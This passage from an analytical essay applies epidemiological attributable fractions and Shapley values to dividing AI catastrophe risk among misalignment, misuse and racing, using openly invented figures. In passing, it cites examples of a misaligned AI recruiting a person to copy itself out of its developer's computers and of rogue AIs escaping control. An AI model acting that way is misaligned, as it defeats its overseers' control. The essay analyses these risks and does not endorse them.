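# Shapley values and sequential decompositions for sharing AI risk among causes

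## Why the shares of an AI risk can add up to more than 100 percent

Risk attribution divides the probability of a harm among its causes. In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the harm is usually a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, and people ask how much of the risk is due to misalignment, how much to misuse and how much to racing. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against what its developers intended. Misuse means that a person directs a system to do harm. Racing means that companies or states, afraid of falling behind one another, build and release systems faster than they can make them safe. A percentage for each cause would seem to help a foundation with a fixed budget decide which of these problems to work on.

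The percentage of an AI risk due to each cause can be defined exactly and computed from a model of the risk, but these percentages need not add up to 100. Epidemiologists, who have calculated the fraction of a disease due to smoking or diet since the early 1950s, ran into this problem long ago, and economists ran into a similar one when they split poverty and inequality into parts. Both fields adopted the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contributions so that the shares add up to the total. It is less clear whether these shares describe anything in the world or only make the numbers add up.

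### One catastrophe, several categories

Published lists of AI risks seem to offer ready-made categories for dividing up the total risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks (chiefly accidents at the companies that build the systems) and rogue AIs that escape human control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which are harms from the interaction of many parties that no single party could have prevented. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. Chin (2025) compared more than a dozen such schemes in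 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because a single catastrophe can belong to several categories at once. Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which a race pushes a company to save money on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. If that ends in disaster, the race and the malice were both necessary, so it would be odd to count the deaths under only one of them.

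The same difficulty came up in a dispute on the forum LessWrong in early 2023. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected to sorting AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. Krueger argued that most of the risk is structural, like climate change, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large private gain. One commenter defended the two categories as a natural distinction between results the developers intended and results they did not, then raised the hard case of a would-be dictator who builds a powerful AI and fails to align it. The commenter called this an accident, because a person's aims make no difference if the system does not pursue them.

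That rule may be fine for labelling, but it is a poor guide to what would have averted the disaster. Without the dictator's ambition, nobody would have built the system. Calling the disaster an "accident" singles out the alignment failure, but fixing that might have helped very little, because the dictator would then have succeeded, which most people would also call a catastrophe.

### Causes, baselines and the risk function

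Treating misalignment, misuse and racing as causes of catastrophe, rather than kinds of catastrophe, removes much of this confusion. A *cause* here is a factor that raises the probability of catastrophe and that one can imagine being absent. Any number of causes can contribute to the same event.

To imagine a cause absent, one has to choose a *baseline*, the state that replaces the cause when it is "removed". Epidemiologists choose one for every risk factor they study. For smoking the choice is easy, since zero tobacco carries the least risk. Zero blood pressure would be absurd, so researchers use a systolic pressure of about 120, as *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) explains. The paper calls the choice of baseline an "often-underappreciated element" of such studies. Racing between AI developers is more like blood pressure than smoking, since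 its baseline could be a world with a single developer, a treaty that slows everyone down, or the level of competition in some earlier year.

The *risk function*, v(S), is the probability of catastrophe when the causes in the set S are present and all others are at their baselines. It describes what would happen under an intervention, not what we observe where a cause happens to be missing. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, a 2020 epidemiology paper, uses the same idea to define each person's disease outcome if someone had set chosen risk factors to chosen values.

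Two further quantities follow. Let N stand for all the causes together, so that v(N) is the total risk.

- The *first-removal effect* of a cause is the fall in risk when that cause goes and all the others stay: v(N) − v(N without the cause).
- The *attributable fraction* of a cause is its first-removal effect divided by the total risk v(N).

The second of these is the standard measure in epidemiology, which Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* traces to a 1953 paper by Levin on lung cancer. To estimate it, researchers fit a statistical model to data on real people, reclassify everyone as unexposed, and compare the number of cases the model then predicts with the number that occurred.

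Because causes affect one another, "removing" one requires specifying more than its baseline level. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AI of human-level generality would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. The risk that remains in a world without misalignment therefore depends on whether its AI systems obey whoever holds them or refuse to do grave harm. Part of the effect of racing may also run through misalignment, because hurried developers align their systems badly, so anyone who removes racing has to decide whether alignment improves as a result. Plass and colleagues encounter the same problem with diet, where the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide tally of ill health, assumes that drinking little milk does its harm entirely through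 low calcium. The rest of this discussion assumes that these choices have been made and that v(S) reflects them.

### The three-cause example

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the following table uses invented figures that are easy to work with. M stands for misalignment, U for misuse and R for racing.

| Causes present | v(S), probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| M | 2% |
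| U | 1% |
| R | 0% |
| M and U | 3% |
| M and R | 4% |
| U and R | 2% |
| M, U and R | 12% |

Each line has a plausible explanation. Racing alone adds no risk, because well-behaved systems used by well-meaning people do no great damage however fast they arrive. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, another forum post, would treat such a cause as a "risk factor", which makes other dangers worse, though its author acknowledges in a reply that the boundary with sources of risk is fuzzy. Without a race, misalignment and misuse together give a risk of 3 percent, the sum of their separate risks. Racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk from misalignment, since hurried developers release systems that a slower industry would have caught, and 1 point to the risk from misuse, since they also guard their models badly. With all three causes present, the risk rises to 12 percent. For example, a rushed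 company might lose a badly aligned model to a group that removes its remaining safeguards and sets it loose.

Removing each cause in turn from the world with all three gives these results.

| Cause removed | Risk that remains | First-removal effect | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2% | 10 points | 10/12, or 83% |
| Misuse | 4% | 8 points | 8/12, or 67% |
| Racing | 3% | 9 points | 9/12, or 75% |
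| Sum | | 27 points | 225% |

Racing, which causes no catastrophe by itself, has an attributable fraction of 75 percent, higher than that of misuse. The fractions also depend on how we define the removal of a cause. If aligned systems served malicious users so well that misuse and racing alone produced a risk of 6 percent instead of 2, the fraction for misalignment would drop from 83 to 50 percent, even though nothing would change in the world where all three causes operate.

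### Why 225 percent is not a mistake

Each of the three fractions compares the world as it is with a different hypothetical world. For the 83 percent figure, that world has misuse and racing but no misalignment. For the 75 percent figure, it has misalignment and misuse but no race. Because the comparisons use different worlds, the fractions need not add up to any particular total.

Shares also add up to more than 100 percent in real data. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses published lung-cancer rates for workers: 0.12 percent with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, and 4.51 percent with both. For workers with both exposures, removing smoking lowers the risk from 4.51 to 0.67 percent, which is an attributable fraction of 85 percent. Removing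 asbestos instead lowers it to 0.95 percent, a fraction of 79 percent, so the two fractions add up to 164 percent.

To see where the excess comes from, it helps to look at individual workers, whom Luo and colleagues sort into types by what would have happened to them under each combination of exposures. Some would get cancer only if they had both exposures. Removing either one saves them, so they count toward the fraction for smoking and again toward the fraction for asbestos. Others would get cancer from either exposure on its own. Removing just one of the two does nothing for these workers, and they count toward neither fraction. For two causes, A and B, the balance between these groups has a simple expression:

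sum of the first-removal effects = v(AB) + [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)]

With two causes, the fractions add up to more than 100 percent exactly when the risk with both present exceeds the sum of the risks with each alone. With three causes, the total can count the same catastrophe three times. If a catastrophe needs misalignment, misuse and a race, removing any one of them prevents it, so it counts toward all three fractions.

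Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, makes the stronger claim that the fractions for separate causes of an outcome "necessarily must exceed 100%", but this is not always true. If racing is permanently removed from the three-cause example, the total risk is 3 percent, and the fractions are 2/3 for misalignment and 1/3 for misuse, which add up to exactly 100 percent. The sum can also be well below 100 percent. If either of two causes alone would produce a 5 percent risk, and both together produce the same 5 percent, removing one changes nothing. Both fractions are therefore zero, although removing both causes would eliminate the risk. A low attributable fraction thus does not prove that a cause plays little part. Columbia Public Health makes a related distinction between the excess cases that would not have occurred without an exposure,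 which studies can estimate, and all the cases in which the exposure played a part, which they cannot estimate directly.

But Krieger's point holds when causes do need each other. The clearest example is phenylketonuria, a disorder that damages the brain when a person with a faulty metabolic gene eats food containing the amino acid phenylalanine. The damage requires both the gene and the phenylalanine, so the disease is 100 percent genetic and 100 percent environmental. The total can be even higher for diseases with many causes. Plass and colleagues add up the fractions of ischemic heart disease in the European Union due to diet, blood pressure, cholesterol, tobacco and other factors, and get 269 percent.

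A large total can even be welcome. Krieger quotes the World Health Organization, which concluded from such totals in a 2002 report that "different sets of interventions can produce the same goal". In the three-cause example, the shares add up to 225 percent because much of the same risk could be reduced by acting on any of the three causes.

### Reading the fractions as slices

The effect of removing a cause depends on which causes have already been removed, so the fractions can't be read as parts of a whole. Ending misalignment would remove 10 of the 12 points of risk, or 83 percent, but this doesn't mean that misuse and racing share only the other 17 percent. Ending racing first would remove 9 points, but ending it after misalignment could remove at most the 2 points that remain. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, a 2026 paper about the funding of medicine,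 finds the same fault in statistics that assign every loss of health to one cause, because they create the illusion that the causes are independent and that removing one would save exactly the amount assigned to it.

Warnings have done little to stop people from treating such shares as parts of a whole. In 1981 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States. They knew that causes interact, said that a balance sheet adding up to 100 percent would be inappropriate, and hoped that nobody would add the figures together. But their best estimates came to 97 percent, and by Krieger's account scientists and journalists have treated them as parts of a whole ever since. Peto reissued the table in 1985 with nearly the same numbers, a new bottom line of "200 or more", and a note that the earlier closeness to 100 was a coincidence.

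One response is to make the shares add up to 100 percent. The crudest method divides each share by the total of 225 percent, which gives misalignment 37 percent, misuse 30 and racing 33. But removing a cause does not lower the risk by any of these amounts, so it is hard to say what they measure. The Shapley value is a more careful method, which averages the effect of removing a cause over every order in which the causes could be removed. The best argument for making the shares add up is that people sometimes have a fixed total to divide. A court that awards damages to a worker who smoked and breathed asbestos has one amount to apportion, and a foundation has one budget. But it does not follow that the risk itself divides into portions that match the payments.

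The alternative is not to divide the risk among causes, which is roughly what Krieger recommends for public health. An analyst could publish the attributable fractions with a warning not to add them, report separately the risk that arises only when several causes occur together, or publish the whole risk function. The whole function keeps all the information and adds nothing to it, but it is harder to read. It has a value for every combination of causes, so three causes give eight values and ten give 1,024.

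## Removing causes one after another

Each attributable fraction in the three-cause example starts from the full risk of 12 percent. If the causes go one at a time instead, each removal starts from the risk that the earlier removals left, so no part of the risk counts twice. The *sequential attributable fraction* of a cause is the fall in risk at its turn, divided by the total:

[v(causes present before the removal) − v(causes present after it)] ÷ v(N)

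Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced this measure to epidemiology in 1995. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, cite Eide and Gefeller's example of chronic cough. Smoking accounted for 41.2 percent of cases, and smoking together with dust at work accounted for 51.2 percent. If smoking is removed first, its sequential fraction is 41.2 percent and that of dust is the remaining 10 percent.

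The sum is the same in every order because the intermediate risks cancel. If misalignment goes first, then misuse, then racing, the three falls in risk are:

[v(MUR) − v(UR)] + [v(UR) − v(R)] + [v(R) − v(none)] = v(MUR) − v(none)

In numbers, this is (12 − 2) + (2 − 0) + (0 − 0) = 12 points. Another order would pass through different intermediate risks, but each would still be subtracted once and added once.

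The sequential fractions add up to 100 percent only if no risk remains after all the causes are removed. The asbestos workers described earlier would still have a 0.12 percent risk of lung cancer with neither exposure, so their fractions add up to 97 percent. Removing smoking first attributes 85 percent of the risk to smoking and 12 percent to asbestos, while removing asbestos first attributes 79 percent to asbestos and 18 percent to smoking.

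### Six ways to divide 12 points

Three causes can go in six different orders. The table shows how far the risk falls, in percentage points, when each cause goes.

| Order of removal | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing | Racing's fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, U, R | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| M, R, U | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| U, M, R | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| U, R, M | 2 | 8 | 2 | 17% |
| R, M, U | 2 | 1 | 9 | 75% |
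| R, U, M | 2 | 1 | 9 | 75% |

Every row adds up to 12 points, but racing's share of the risk ranges from 0 to 75 percent, misalignment's from 17 to 83 percent, and misuse's from 8 to 67 percent. In every row, the cause removed first has the largest share.

Breaking the 12 points down further shows why. Misalignment produces 2 of them by itself, and misuse produces 1 by itself. Another 2 appear only when misalignment and racing are both present, and 1 appears only when misuse and racing are both present. The other 6 need all three causes. A *joint term* is the part of the risk that appears only when all the causes in a set are present. It equals the total risk from that set minus the parts that smaller sets of those causes produce, so for all three causes it is 12 − 2 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 6.

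A joint term vanishes when any one of its causes is removed, so all of it counts toward whichever is removed first. Racing takes part in joint terms worth 9 points, and if it is removed first, its effect is all 9. If misalignment has already been removed, racing's effect is only the 1 point it shares with misuse. If racing is removed last, it has no effect. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, sets out the general result from game theory that when no joint term is negative, a member's contribution never shrinks as the group grows. A cause therefore has its largest effect when it is removed first, with all the others still present.

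The order in which causes are removed also changes their shares in real data. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, studied heart disease in 2,217 Americans aged 40 and over. They fitted a statistical model with seven risk factors and removed the factors in two opposite orders, the first of which began with age and ended with smoking and then diabetes. The fractions of heart disease attributed to the factors added up to 90.3 percent both times. But the fraction for being 60 or older fell from 54.0 percent in the first order to 13.3 percent in the reverse, while smoking rose from 3.9 to 20.8 percent and diabetes from 1.3 to 11.0 percent.

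The order of removal makes little difference when causes hardly interact. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) gives an example with simulated stroke data. Smoking alone accounts for 11.3 percent of strokes, high blood pressure alone for 26.9 percent, and the two together for 37.5 percent. The fraction for smoking is therefore 11.3 percent if it is removed first and 10.6 percent if it is removed after high blood pressure.

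The pattern reverses when either of two causes would produce the full risk by itself, as in the earlier case where the risk was 5 percent with either cause or with both. Suppose the causes are companies A and B, which each plan to publish the same dangerous AI model. The joint term is now negative, at 5 − 5 − 5 = −5 points. Stopping A first doesn't reduce the risk, since B still publishes. Stopping B afterwards removes all 5 points. B's sequential fraction is therefore 100 percent and A's is zero, although both companies do the same thing. Stopping B first would swap these figures.

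Lawyers have a similar problem with overdetermined causation. The usual "but-for" test in tort law is whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act, and here each company could truthfully say that it would have. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, note that applying the test strictly leads to paradoxes and to results that violate common sense. Removing the companies in sequence does account for the whole risk, but it assigns all of it to whichever company is last in the list.

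### Causes that change other causes

So far, order has mattered because an earlier removal has already prevented some of the harm. It can also matter because removing one cause changes another. Suppose a health service improves everyone's diet and then treats high blood pressure. The treatment can't prevent the strokes that the better diet has already prevented. The diet has also lowered some people's blood pressure, leaving less high blood pressure to treat. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* separates these two effects and explains that the usual calculations allow for the strokes already prevented but not for the change in blood pressure. In its analysis of stroke data, the researchers attributed a larger fraction of strokes to physical inactivity once they counted its effects through conditions such as high blood pressure.

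Counting such indirect effects takes more than one statistical model. Ferguson and O'Connell describe a procedure that starts from a diagram of which factors affect which others. To remove smoking, the analyst first sets everyone in the data to "non-smoker". Fitted models then generate new values for whatever smoking affects directly, such as blood pressure, then for whatever those factors affect, and so on until they reach the disease. The next removal starts from this altered population. A missing arrow or common cause in the diagram can bias all the results.

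Mason and Tu use an invented data set about a developmental disability in children to isolate the effect of one cause on another. Risk factor A might be smoking in pregnancy and risk factor B low birth weight. Children with A are 1.2 times as likely to have B as children without A. Each factor adds 1 percentage point to a child's risk, whether or not the other is present, so no individual child's risk has a joint term.

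The published figures imply 2,750 children, of whom 1,250 have A, and 50 cases of the disability. Mason and Tu remove A first because it comes earlier in the causal chain. This prevents 26.67 percent of the cases. Most of these are direct effects of A, but a little under one case is prevented because removing A also means that about 83 fewer children have B. Removing B then prevents another 18.33 percent, for a total of 45 percent. In the opposite order, removing B prevents 20 percent and removing A prevents 25, for the same total. The difference of 1.67 points is the cases that A causes through B, which are counted under whichever cause is removed first.

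When the two factors interact, Mason and Tu no longer assign every case to one factor or the other. In a second invented data set, A and B are unrelated, and there are 12 cases among the children who have both, fewer than the 20 expected from the separate effects. Mason and Tu attribute 33 percent of all cases to the two factors and list another 19 percent separately as interaction. They criticise Eide and Gefeller for adding this remainder to whichever factor comes later. But a separate entry is also awkward when causes reinforce each other, because their individual fractions add up to more than the total, and subtracting them from it gives a negative number. For the asbestos workers it would be 97 − 164, or minus 67 percent.

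Racing also has indirect effects, because hurried developers align their systems badly. Suppose the 3 percent risk that remains without racing reflects more careful alignment work. If an analyst removed racing but kept alignment work at its hurried standard, 6 percent might remain. If the analyst then removes misalignment and finally misuse, racing accounts for 6 percentage points instead of 9, and misalignment for 5 instead of 2. This counts the 3 points from hurried alignment work under misalignment, though they could equally count under racing. If the analyst removes misalignment first, the choice makes no difference, because there is no misalignment left for racing to worsen.

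### When the order is a fact

Researchers must choose an order of removal before they can calculate these fractions, and in many studies no fact about the causes determines that order. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, observe that the order "may be arbitrary" because, for instance, many risk factors for heart disease occur at the same time. The order can also be artificial. One sequence in the heart-disease study by Rückinger and colleagues begins by making everyone younger than 60 and female, which no health service can do.

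According to Mason and Tu, Eide and Gefeller proposed removing the factor with the largest attributable fraction first. This seems sensible for someone who can afford only one programme, but it exaggerates small differences when used to divide the risk. In the three-cause example, misalignment would go first because its 10 points narrowly exceed racing's 9, and racing would then get at most 1 point.

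Ordering causes by their place in a causal chain still leaves a choice of direction, although it seems less arbitrary. Suppose that a race begins, hurried companies then build misaligned systems, and malicious people finally get hold of one. If we add the causes in the order they arrive, racing contributes nothing, misalignment adds 4 points and misuse adds 8. Removing misuse first and racing last gives the same figures. Mason and Tu's rule, which removes the earliest cause first, gives racing 9 points. Racing's fraction is therefore zero in one calculation and 75 percent in the other, even though both take into account that the race came first.

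*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) describes a similar choice in explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. An analyst who knows the causal chain can still favour either root causes or immediate ones. Frye, Rowat and Feige trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they placed age, sex, race and native country ahead of features such as education and marital status, sex went from a fairly small share of the model's accuracy to the largest. The data and network were the same, but sex now also got credit for what it revealed about the later features.

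Mason and Tu's rule is best understood as a convention that credits early causes with the harm they do through later ones. It is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much harm smoking in pregnancy does by every route. It doesn't show which cause people will remove first. Doctors, for example, often treat high blood pressure in people who go on smoking. Mason and Tu call their procedure descriptive and say that it rests on a causal model that "may or may not be true".

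In some legal cases the order of events is beyond dispute. For example, a careless driver injures a pedestrian, and a careless surgeon then makes the injury worse. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, model such cases as "sequential liability games", in which one wrongful act follows another. The order alone doesn't settle who should pay, because the surgeon did the extra damage but there would have been no operation without the driver. Ferey and Dehez use a weighted Shapley value, which can account for how responsible each party was.

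The order of removal matters most clearly when people plan to remove the causes in that order. Ferguson and O'Connell say that sequential fractions are of practical interest when health programmes follow one another, since an official may want to know what to target after a successful campaign against smoking. Ferguson and colleagues go further and say that if only one order of removal were possible and known, its sequential fractions would be the correct way to divide the total.

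Suppose governments have signed a treaty meant to end the race between AI developers, and a foundation is deciding whether to fund alignment research that will produce results later. If the treaty is sure to work, solving misalignment will remove only 2 points of risk, because the treaty will already have removed 9. If the treaty is sure to fail, solving misalignment will remove 10 points. A foundation that knows which will happen can use the matching figure. Without an agreed sequence, a supporter of the treaty can attribute 75 percent of the risk to racing and an opponent can attribute none of it to racing, and both can produce a table that adds up to 100 percent.

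Even a settled plan may not have exactly the effect calculated. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* explains that "removing" a risk factor means comparing the real population with one in which the factor was always absent. A treaty that ended the race in 2030 would not recover the badly aligned models that companies had already released or thieves had already stolen. If the 9 points were calculated for a world that never had a race, the treaty would probably remove fewer.

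## Averaging over every order of removal

When there is no reason to prefer one order of removal over the others, an analyst can average the results over all of them. In the three-cause example, removing misalignment lowers the risk by 10, 10, 4, 2, 2 or 2 percentage points, depending on the order, and the mean is 5 points. The means for misuse and racing are 3.5 points each. The three means add up to 12 points because the reductions in each of the six orders do. Misalignment therefore accounts for 41.7 percent of the total risk, and misuse and racing for 29.2 percent each.

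A cause's mean in percentage points is its *Shapley value*, and that mean divided by the total risk is its *average attributable fraction*. Averaging avoids the odd results of picking one order. The two companies that plan to publish the same dangerous model each get 50 percent, instead of one getting 100 and the other zero. For the workers who both smoked and breathed asbestos, smoking gets about 52 percent of the lung-cancer risk and asbestos about 46 percent, and the small remainder is due to neither.

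### The formula

With n causes there are n! possible orders, where n! is the product n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The Shapley value of cause i is:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(causes present just before i goes) − v(causes present just after)]

Many orders repeat the same comparison. If racing goes last, for example, its contribution is the same whether misalignment or misuse went first. Collecting the repeats gives a shorter formula, with one term for each set S of causes that could remain after i has gone:

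φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of causes in S, and the weight is the proportion of removal orders in which exactly the causes in S remain after i is removed. In these orders, the n − s − 1 other causes outside S are removed before i, in any of (n − s − 1)! orders, and the s causes in S are removed after i, in any of s! orders. By convention, 0! is 1. For racing, the calculation has four terms.

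| Causes left after racing goes | Weight | Fall in risk | Weight × fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and misuse | 1/3 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3.00 |
| Misalignment | 1/6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.33 |
| Misuse | 1/6 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.17 |
| None | 1/3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1 | | 3.50 |

The joint terms give a quicker way to calculate these averages. In a random order, each cause behind a joint term is equally likely to be removed first and credited with the whole term, so averaging splits the term equally among its causes. Misalignment gets the 2 points it produces alone, half of the 2 points it shares with racing, and a third of the 6 points that need all three causes, for a total of 5. Misuse gets 1 point of its own, half of the 1 point it shares with racing, and 2 of the 6, for a total of 3.5. Racing has no points of its own, but it gets 1 from its joint term with misalignment, half a point from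 its joint term with misuse, and 2 of the 6. Its total is therefore also 3.5, even though it can't cause a catastrophe by itself.

### From coalitions to risk factors

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for cooperative games. In such a game, every coalition of players has a worth, such as the profit it could earn, and the players must divide what they earn when they all work together. Shapley gave each player the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over all orders of joining. For risk, the causes are the players and v(S) is the worth of a coalition S. Averaging over orders of removal gives the same result as averaging over orders of joining, because reversing every order produces the same set of orders.

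Cox (1985), in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, used the rule to divide a risk among interacting causes and justified it as the only one that satisfied three principles of "risk accounting". Epidemiologists adopted it about ten years later. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2021), in *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors*, trace the sequential and average attributable fractions that Eide and Gefeller introduced in 1995 back to Cox's results. Land and Gefeller in 1997, and Gefeller, Land and Eide in 1998, justified the average in game-theoretic terms. They worked with attributable risk instead of a general risk function and started from different assumptions than Cox, including symmetry, which in game theory means that two factors with the same effects get the same share.

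In the title of their 1995 paper, Eide and Gefeller call the fractions "aids in the selection of preventive strategies". Eide later included the paper in a doctoral thesis, *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (2008), which lists two other uses for attributable fractions: describing how much of a disease can be attributed to an exposure, and dividing legal responsibility among those who caused the exposure.

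Not all of these uses need an average. The thesis cites an Italian estimate that 15.0 percent of breast cancer cases might not have occurred if everyone had eaten at least a certain amount of beta-carotene, and 21.5 percent if everyone had also eaten enough vitamin E. If the estimates are causal, an official planning to promote beta-carotene and then vitamin E can expect reductions of 15.0 and 6.5 percent. Averaging these with the figures for the opposite order would make the forecast less accurate.

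Chronic cough in Hordaland County, Norway, became the standard example. Ferguson and colleagues reanalysed data from a random sample of 4,270 residents, using three risk factors: smoking, exposure to dust or gas at work, and urban or rural residence. The average attributable fractions were 35.0 percent for smoking, 12.5 percent for dust or gas, and 12.7 percent for residence, which sum to the combined fraction of 60.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 25.3 to 44.6 percent for smoking and from 4.8 to 20.7 percent for residence.

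### Proportional risk allocation

*Proportional risk allocation* is a rival method that doesn't use orders of removal. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano credit it to McElduff and colleagues (2002) and to Llorca and Delgado-Rodríguez (2004). It divides the whole excess risk, including any that arises only jointly, in proportion to the excess risk that each cause produces by itself. For the asbestos workers, this gives smoking about 59 percent and asbestos about 39 percent. With two causes, the method always agrees with the Shapley value about which share is larger, but it makes the difference between them larger when the causes reinforce each other.

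With three causes, the two methods can also rank the causes differently. Misalignment, misuse and racing, each acting alone, produce risks of 2, 1 and 0 percent, so proportional allocation divides the 12 points into 8, 4 and 0. Racing gets nothing, although ending the race would remove 9 points. If misalignment and racing together produced a risk of 5 percent instead of 4, with every other figure unchanged, the Shapley value of racing would rise to 3.7 points and that of misuse would fall to 3.2, so racing would rank above misuse. The proportional shares would still be 8, 4 and 0, because proportional allocation ignores the risks that pairs of causes produce.

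Both methods start from the same risks, so no further data could show which one is right. But proportional allocation has a serious weakness when causes do harm only in combination. For phenylketonuria, it would have to divide the disease between gene and diet in the ratio zero to zero, whereas averaging assigns half to each.

### Ten risk factors for stroke

Eide and Gefeller first defined the attributable fraction as the proportion by which disease would fall if everyone had the same risk as people in the lowest exposure category. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* objects that this definition isn't causal, since people in the lowest category may be healthier for other reasons. Taken literally, the definition would let researchers attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor. The paper instead defines the fractions in terms of interventions.

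The researchers applied this to INTERSTROKE, a study of stroke patients and healthy controls in 32 countries. They used only the patients with ischemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, and the controls matched to them by age, sex and region. They assumed that disease develops in stages. Education, age, sex and region affect behaviour, such as smoking and exercise. Behaviour affects physical measures such as blood pressure, which affect diabetes and heart conditions. Variables at any stage can affect stroke directly.

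The researchers drew 10,000 random orders of removal, simulated each removal with a chain of fitted models, and averaged each factor's sequential fractions across the orders. They then repeated the analysis with a simpler causal diagram in which every factor affects stroke directly and none works through another.

| Risk factor | Average fraction, with indirect effects | Average fraction, direct effects only |
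|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Physical inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Blood lipids | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Waist-to-hip ratio | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Diet | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Heart conditions | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Stress | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Removing all ten factors would prevent 88.6 percent of the strokes under either diagram, apart from rounding in the table. Since the total stays the same, a larger share for one factor means smaller shares for others. When the researchers count indirect effects, inactivity, stress and diet gain a combined 3.7 points, and the other seven factors lose the same amount. Inactivity accounts for most of the change.

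The choice of diagram affects the average less than it affects some of the sequential fractions being averaged. The two diagrams differ most when inactivity is removed first, while the conditions through which it acts are still present. The researchers also point out that errors in different sequential fractions can partly cancel in the average. This makes the average more stable, but it can hide errors in the fractions that someone planning a particular programme would need.

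The results for alcohol show how much the shares depend on the fitted models. Binge drinkers had 65 percent higher odds of high blood pressure than non-drinkers, but 44 percent lower odds of being in the worst third for blood lipids and slightly lower odds of heart conditions. Alcohol's share therefore fell when the researchers counted its indirect effects. They warn that heart conditions may be affecting drinking instead, because people may drink less after a doctor diagnoses an irregular heartbeat.

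Reverse causation is a particular danger in a study that interviews people after their strokes. No one can verify that the diagram includes every common cause, and dividing continuous measures such as blood lipids into thirds may leave some confounding uncorrected. The researchers call their diagram and models rough approximations at best and ask readers to focus more on the method than on the estimates.

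They also worry about what "removing" a bad diet means. In the calculation, it means giving everyone a diet score in the healthiest third of participants. People could reach that score by eating very different foods, with different effects on stroke, so the 7.3 percent can't be attributed to any particular change in diet. Averaging over orders doesn't fix this, because every order uses the same vague intervention. An average attributable fraction for racing would have the same problem if the analyst left its baseline vague.

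### Sampling the orders

Ten risk factors can be removed in 3,628,800 orders, but the shorter formula needs only the risk for each of the 1,024 sets of factors. Ferguson and O'Connell, who published software for these calculations in 2024, consider the exact method feasible for up to about ten factors. In their simulated stroke data, the exact averages were 26.4 percent for high blood pressure, 10.1 percent for smoking and 3.9 percent for diabetes. With more factors, analysts usually average over a random sample of orders.

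Ferguson and colleagues tested this on an invented disease that depended on 25 genetic variants, all equally common and equally harmful. Together the variants accounted for 64.4 percent of cases, so each should get about 2.6 percent. The exact formula requires calculating the risk for more than 33 million sets of variants. The researchers estimated that this would take a desktop computer just over three years with data on 2,000 people. Sampling 1,000 orders took about two minutes, and the sampling error was generally below 0.1 percentage points.

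The number of orders needed depends on how much a cause's contribution varies between them. With m sampled orders, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × (standard deviation of the contributions) ÷ √m. In the genetic example, the standard deviation was about 1 percentage point, so a margin of 0.1 points would take 384 orders. In the three-cause example, racing's contributions range from 0 to 9 points and have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the same margin would take about 6,000 orders. A model of AI risk with many strongly interacting causes would therefore need a larger sample than most studies of disease.

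Averaging over more orders does not correct for poor data or a badly fitted model. Studies like INTERSTROKE recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain, and analysts have to correct for this. When Ferguson and colleagues left out the correction in simulations based on the Hordaland data, the average fraction for smoking was 27.4 percent instead of 35.0. There are no cases of AI catastrophe to count, so the values of v(S) have to come from models or expert judgement. Sampling 10,000 orders would give a precise average of those values even if all of them were wrong.

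### What the average measures

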